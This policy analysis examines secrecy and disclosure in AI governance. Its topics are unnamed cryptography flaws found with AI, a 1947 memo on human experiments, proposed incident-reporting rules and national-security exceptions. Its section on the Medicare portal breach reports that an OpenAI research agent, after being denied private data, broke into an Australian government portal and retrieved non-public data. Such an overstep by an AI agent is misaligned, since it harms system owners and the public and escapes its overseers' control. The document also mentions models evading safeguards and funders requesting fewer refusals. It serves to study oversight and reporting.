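Secrecy is a reasonable risk for a system that its owner can repair by mid-2027. For a system that stays unrepaired until the end of 2030, secrecy works well only if the secret lasts about as long as IBM's did. Computers in satellites or industrial machinery could take even longer to repair, since the NSA (2026) warns that some built-in security features are difficult or impossible to update after purchase.

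The assumption of a constant chance of discovery is probably too simple for AI. A weak model might search for years and find nothing, while a stronger one finds the flaw in days. The time before someone else finds it would then depend mainly on how far behind the next developer is. If a foreign laboratory needed a year to build a comparable model, and then looked in the right place, Anthropic and OpenAI would have moved their own systems in time, but many of their customers would not. The companies seem to accept this reasoning, since they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs" and endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

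Even a repair finished before adversaries learn to break the encryption can't protect messages they have already recorded. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. If an adversary recorded a diplomatic cable in 2026 and learns how to break its encryption in 2029, upgrading the embassy's computers in 2027 will not have protected that cable. Secrecy about the method could still delay the adversary from reading it.

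### Conflicting descriptions of the threat

On 2 December the NSA described the discoveries, together with concerns about quantum computing, as "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day it issued a joint statement with the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The three bodies assessed that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned.

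Both descriptions can be accurate. An attack might cost too much for ordinary criminals today but become cheaper over the next few years. It might matter more to a military network that must keep secrets for decades than to someone buying shoes online. But an organisation planning an expensive upgrade can't tell from either description how urgent its own upgrade is.

Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the NSA had briefed, also saw no immediate threat from the discovery, though *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as calling it "new" and "valid". Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had also received a briefing but sounded much more alarmed. He told people to assume that the discovery affected anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main families of older algorithms.

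Outsiders soon tried to work out the rest. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces an analysis by Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software. From the details of the NSA's guidance, Valsorda inferred that the discovery had probably broken or greatly weakened 256-bit elliptic curves, while RSA and a larger curve might still be safe as a stopgap. He published this guess, which may be wrong, within about a day of the announcement.

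Naming the affected algorithms would help system owners decide what to fix first, and perhaps let them switch to a safer existing algorithm while they prepare for a new one. It would also narrow an attacker's search, but Valsorda's analysis suggests that a capable attacker already has a good idea where to look. The case for withholding the names is therefore much weaker than for withholding the method.

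Withholding the names could also frighten people into hasty upgrades that cause damage. Soghoian fears a rush without the years of planning and testing that went into fixing the Y2K date problem, and warns that changes to important systems could take them offline. He also points out that NIST's statement of confidence in the post-quantum standards seems to concern separate research that Anthropic had published in November, and doesn't directly address the secret findings. Two days later, the companies said that the new standards don't share the weaknesses.

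Soghoian also suggests that the NSA may have known about the weaknesses for years. Whitehouse called the discovery new, but he might not know what an allied agency had found, or might not be free to reveal it. An agency kept similar knowledge secret in the case of DES, though that is not evidence that the NSA did so here. If it did, it probably wanted to read other people's messages, and work on a public fix would have started years late.

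### The 1947 memorandum on human experiments

Officials can also use secrecy to hide harm that they or their colleagues have caused. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the American atomic programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how long it stays in the body, which would help the programme set safety limits for its workers. In 1995 the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, appointed by President Clinton, reported that it had found little evidence that the patients had known what they were receiving.

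The committee's report includes a memorandum of 17 April 1947 from Colonel O. G. Haywood of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had just taken over the programme. Haywood wrote that officials should classify as secret, and not release, any documents about human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

Some early secrecy about plutonium had a military purpose, because the United States was using the metal to build bombs. Haywood gave different reasons for secrecy. An enemy could do little with the news that doctors had injected a patient without consent, but the patient could have used it to seek medical care or compensation. Comparing repair time with rediscovery time makes no sense here, because repairing the harm included telling the patient about it.

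A log of a military AI targeting system's mistakes might help an adversary deceive the system, but it might also show that the system had contributed to civilian deaths. Officials could have good reason to classify the technical details but misuse the same classification to hide the deaths. A laboratory that wants to keep its contract has a similar incentive to stay quiet.

Secrecy about mathematics can last only so long, because outsiders can eventually find the same flaw themselves. But nobody can work out what a doctor injected into a particular patient in 1945 without the records or physical evidence. The Atomic Energy Commission did not start telling the surviving patients until 1974, when most of the 18 who had been injected were dead.

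## Rules proposed to protect safety decisions from funders

Most of what the public knows about funders' influence on AI laboratories came from lawsuits, leaks or companies' voluntary disclosures, because few rules required anyone to disclose it. Legislators and researchers have proposed rules that would reduce reliance on these sources. The proposals differ in an important respect, which is who would receive the information. Under some of them, it would be the funder.

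### The Senate bill on Pentagon contractors

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report on their models. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, explains that the defence secretary would have 180 days to write the detailed rules. They would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, which would have to:

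- describe their security practices and who has access to their model weights;
- disclose past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted unprompted;
- report national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovery;
- report vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour within seven days of finding that they are material;
- certify at least every 90 days that the information is still accurate and complete.

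The sponsors want this for different reasons. Gillibrand said the Pentagon was deploying very powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place". Banks is more worried about spies, and the bill is called the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, he raised concerns about Chinese nationals working in American laboratories.

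The threshold could cover all four of the Pentagon's 2025 awards or none of them, depending on whether it applies to an award's ceiling or to the amount initially committed. Each award had a ceiling of $200 million but an initial commitment of only about $2 million.

The bill would give the Pentagon more information about its suppliers without giving outsiders more information about the Pentagon. If a laboratory weakened a safeguard at the Pentagon's request, only the Pentagon would receive the report. In a dispute like the one with Anthropic, officials could also gain leverage by citing a supplier's own account of its model's misbehaviour as grounds for a supply-chain risk designation. But requiring suppliers to report failures may also lead to safer models, and Congress could impose this duty through contracts long before it agrees on a law for the whole industry.

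Critics found a similar weakness in Gillibrand's earlier Senate bill on military AI, *S. 4656* (2026), which went to the Armed Services Committee in June. In *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, one critic, González, asked what the law would achieve if an under secretary such as Emil Michael could still approve "high consequence" uses, including support for lethal targeting.

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, but parts of them could pass in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Banks has described a duty to report insider threats as part of the defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, and its announcement does not mention AI.

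The previous year's defence act already requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that this excludes systems with fewer than 500 users a year and systems still in research. Some of the most powerful models may have only a few users, so the assessments could miss the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

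### Research centres as assessors

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps write the classified test of AI models' hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process has the access and expertise to catch a mistake.

It proposes that the Pentagon appoint some federally funded research and development centres as assessors, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a national security centre run by the non-profit MITRE. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money and have no stake in whether a particular model crosses the threshold. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The government already approves cloud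 services in a similar way. Outside assessors test the services, and officials authorise them.

An extra assessor takes time and money. The Federation of American Scientists considers both manageable because the centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and Pentagon contracts. But those contracts are also the best reason to doubt the centres' independence, because they mean the military funds the assessor.

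Under the second half of the proposal, NIST would consult the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency and publish criteria for choosing trusted partners based on what each organisation does. A water company or a hospital network could check whether it qualified, and could complain if a less suitable organisation with better connections was admitted first. Published criteria might help an adversary guess who has early access, which is a reason to keep the names secret but only a weak reason to hide the criteria.

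The proposal has no legal force. The general idea of outside testing has support in both parties. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked the administration in October to require federal safety standards and independent testing. The administration is unlikely to require either soon. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) describes the White House's opposition to regulating AI as "steadfast", although seven of the 26 founding members of a new House caucus on AI safety are Republicans.

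### Disclosure by the institutes that test models

Institutes that test AI models could publish who pays them, who owns the test questions, who can see the answers, and whether a sponsor can delay or block publication. After the dispute over OpenAI's secret funding of the FrontierMath benchmark, Epoch AI promised to disclose its industry funding and data access. Other testers could adopt the same policy without waiting for a law, and could also disclose any contract terms that limit what they may say.

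California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, but not who paid the evaluators or on what terms.

Disclosing sponsors doesn't remove bias. Medical journals have long asked authors to name their sponsors, yet company-funded trials still reported favourable results more often than independent ones. But researchers could measure that gap only because they knew who had paid for each trial. They can't make the same comparison for AI evaluations while testers can keep their sponsors secret.

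A laboratory can also have a fair reason to keep the sponsor of a test secret temporarily, because naming the sponsor may reveal an unannounced product. A rule could allow this until the first results appear. After that, readers need to know who paid, and the product is usually public by then.

### Reporting routes for staff with classified knowledge

The people best placed to notice a problem in military AI often can't talk about it. OpenAI's 2026 contract provides for its engineers to work inside combatant commands. An engineer there who thought officers were approving a model's targets without checking them could go to prison for showing a journalist the records.

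Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that military programmes often recruit civilian AI researchers without clear disclosure or a way to opt out. People who never expected to handle military secrets may know the least about how to raise a concern lawfully.

The House Armed Services Committee's draft *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities inside the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). Soldiers, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors at any level could make protected reports, and the department would need procedures for handling classified details. An incident could be an event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, could foreseeably cause it, or operates outside its approved guardrails, so staff could report near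 misses as well as actual harm.

The draft gives people who report incidents little protection. It promises that someone who reports in good faith will not face adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone", so an official who wanted to punish the reporter could cite the report together with something else. Wiley, which advises contractors, also expects companies to hesitate before sharing unfinished models if staff can report every weakness in them. That might happen, but it supports a narrower definition of an incident, since the same reluctance could lead a company to hide serious failures.

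A more basic objection is that the defence secretary would choose the official who runs the programme. That may work for reports of a software fault, but would work badly for complaints about the secretary's own policy. An older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 4701, protects many employees of defence contractors who tell Congress or an inspector general about a substantial danger to public safety, though it gives them no right to reveal classified information to someone without clearance. A better programme would also let employees report to cleared congressional staff and an inspector general.

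California's law also protects some laboratory employees who report a catastrophic danger, mainly those whose job is to manage such risks. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. An employee whose report involves classified information could not realistically go to the attorney general and would have to rely on the federal government or the employer.

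According to Basumallik and colleagues, both the House and Senate drafts of the defence bill contained provisions on AI incident reporting by July 2026. Neither provision had become law when the committee released the negotiated text.

### A duty to report incidents

Most protected routes leave it to an individual to speak up. A reporting duty puts the responsibility on the company, and three governments have already adopted one:

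| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| California | State emergency services office | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
| New York | State financial services department | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

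Congress is considering several bills but has passed no general AI law. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June bill that would require developers to report dangerous capabilities. Senator Mark Warner proposed better incident tracking in the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). A House bill from August on military systems went to the Armed Services Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Defense AI Reliability and Reporting Act* (2026).

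OpenAI's July breach of Hugging Face made these efforts more urgent. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules to a broader AI bill on keeping models contained.

Incidents are hard to define well. Wiley complains that the Pentagon draft covers almost any harm, which could make serious reports hard to find among trivial ones. California's definition is too narrow. If a developer loses control of a model, the law generally counts this as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk, but an agent could break into a government computer without meeting either test.

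### The Medicare portal breach

An OpenAI agent broke into a government computer in Australia on 19 June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of a public model, and its task was to research medical spending. After failing to get private data from a health statistics agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

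OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for public tip-offs. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the main cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

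The harm seems to have been limited. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). But he also told Sam Altman that he was disappointed by the late disclosure (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026).

No source attributes the delay to OpenAI's military ties. The incident is a test of whether a reporting rule would work across a border when the company has no obvious military reason to stay quiet.

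OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the breach, and its security team did not know about it for at least part of that time. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, the clock for any reporting deadline would have started after 54 days, and the company waited another 29 days to report it. A 72-hour rule would then have required a report by 15 August, 26 days before the email, and a 15-day rule would have required one 14 days before the email. To shorten the first 54 days, a rule would also have to require developers to monitor their agents while they run.

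Who received the report would have mattered even more than the deadline. Under the Banks–Gillibrand bill, OpenAI might have had to report the agent's behaviour to the Pentagon within a week of judging it material. Under California's law, reports go to a state office. Neither requires the developer to warn the foreign owner of the computer, so American officials could have known about the breach for weeks before Australia did.

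A useful cross-border rule would require the developer to notify both the owner of the affected system and a national contact point. Governments would have to staff that contact point, since even a prompt email can sit unread in a public inbox. Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. It could include such a duty, but enforcing it against an American company would be harder.

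### National-security exceptions

Existing disclosure laws contain national security exceptions, and some of these apply to the decisions a military funder is most likely to influence.

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Act therefore still covers a commercial chatbot that an army also uses, but not a version built only for armies. The duties on the underlying general-purpose model probably continue if the developer also sells that model to civilians in Europe. However, a defence ministry that wanted fewer refusals would normally ask for them in the exempt military version.

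EU governments had a constitutional reason for this exception, because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. The rule still depends on a product's purpose, whereas Simmons-Edler and colleagues would base oversight on what a system does. Under their test, a military system would need extra scrutiny if it helps make or inform decisions about lethal force and depends on machine learning that poses AI-specific risks, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar places. The test would cover a model that only recommends targets to a human officer.

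California's law excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so developers need not plan for harm from a lawful military operation. Developers may also redact published safety documents to protect "the national security of the United States", but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

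The third exception, which could matter most, is that the law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. If a Pentagon contract prohibited a laboratory from reporting an incident to California, the contract would prevail. The word "strictly" should limit the exception to cases in which the company cannot obey both. A state already cannot force anyone to reveal classified information, but the exception also covers unclassified information, so a federal funder could use an ordinary confidentiality clause to narrow the law.

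New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely, with similar wording on redactions and lawful federal activity. Congress might override both states' laws. Basumallik and colleagues wrote that it could try again in the 2027 defence bill, after dropping a similar provision the year before.

Sending sensitive reports to a cleared official outside the department that uses the model could narrow the exceptions. Congress could also regulate military AI directly. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) proposes adding rules on safety, ethics and legal compliance to the 2027 defence bill, which would cover some of the uses that the state laws leave out. Congress could revise these rules in the defence bill it has to pass every year, which would address a possible Pentagon objection that fixed rules would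 go out of date.

### Which outcomes could the rules have changed?

The table shows whether each rule could have changed what happened in five cases, assuming it had been in force at the time and people had obeyed it.

| Rule | Secret funding of FrontierMath | Request for "minimal refusal rates" | Choice of GPT-5.6's first users | Medicare breach | Unnamed algorithms in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
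| Banks–Gillibrand bill | No | No | No | Earlier notice to the Pentagon only | No |
| Research centres as assessors | No | No | Possibly | No | No |
| Published trusted-partner criteria | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Disclosure by testers | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Protected staff reports | No | Possibly | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| Incident reports to the affected owner | No | No | No | Yes, by two to four weeks | No |
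| Narrower security exceptions | No | Possibly | No | No | No |

A research centre might have helped with GPT-5.6 by testing whether the model was dangerous enough to restrict. OpenAI would then have had a finding to challenge instead of an informal request. But the centre's sponsor would probably have been the Pentagon, which is also OpenAI's customer.

Pentagon funding of a centre that tests AI models creates a worse conflict of interest for some questions than for others. The Pentagon wants an accurate measure of how well a model can hack, because a wrong answer could leave its own networks exposed, so a centre it funds could probably measure this fairly. The conflict is much worse if the question is whether a model refuses too much, or whether it is reliable enough for a weapon that commanders already want. A centre that depends on the Pentagon for its next contract would have a reason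 to be lenient, even if nobody asked it to be.

A civilian sponsor would reduce this problem. MITRE already runs a separate cybersecurity centre for NIST, so the arrangement is possible. NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which took Fable 5 off the market in June, so it has conflicts too. Whoever sponsors the work, a fixed multi-year budget and a right to publish an unclassified summary would make it harder to punish a centre for an unwelcome result.

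The request for "minimal refusal rates" is the hardest case for these rules because none of them would clearly have made it public. Under the House draft, staff could report a model that operates outside its approved guardrails. But if the Pentagon and the developer had agreed to loosen those guardrails, a model that followed the new ones would not be breaking any rule. An employee could still have argued that the change would foreseeably cause harm, so the table entry is "possibly".

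A more direct rule would require laboratories to disclose any contract term that changes a model's safeguards. Senator Warren requested the full text of the classified-network agreements, which would give Congress this information for eight companies. The department could fairly refuse to publish a list of what its models will do, since an adversary might use it. It would have a weaker case for hiding from cleared members of Congress the mere fact that a funder had asked for fewer refusals.

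Staff reports might also have helped with the unnamed algorithms of December 2026. A researcher who thought system owners needed the algorithms' names could have made the case to a cleared committee without revealing the attack. The committee might have agreed with the companies and the NSA, but someone with no commercial or codebreaking interest would have reviewed the decision.
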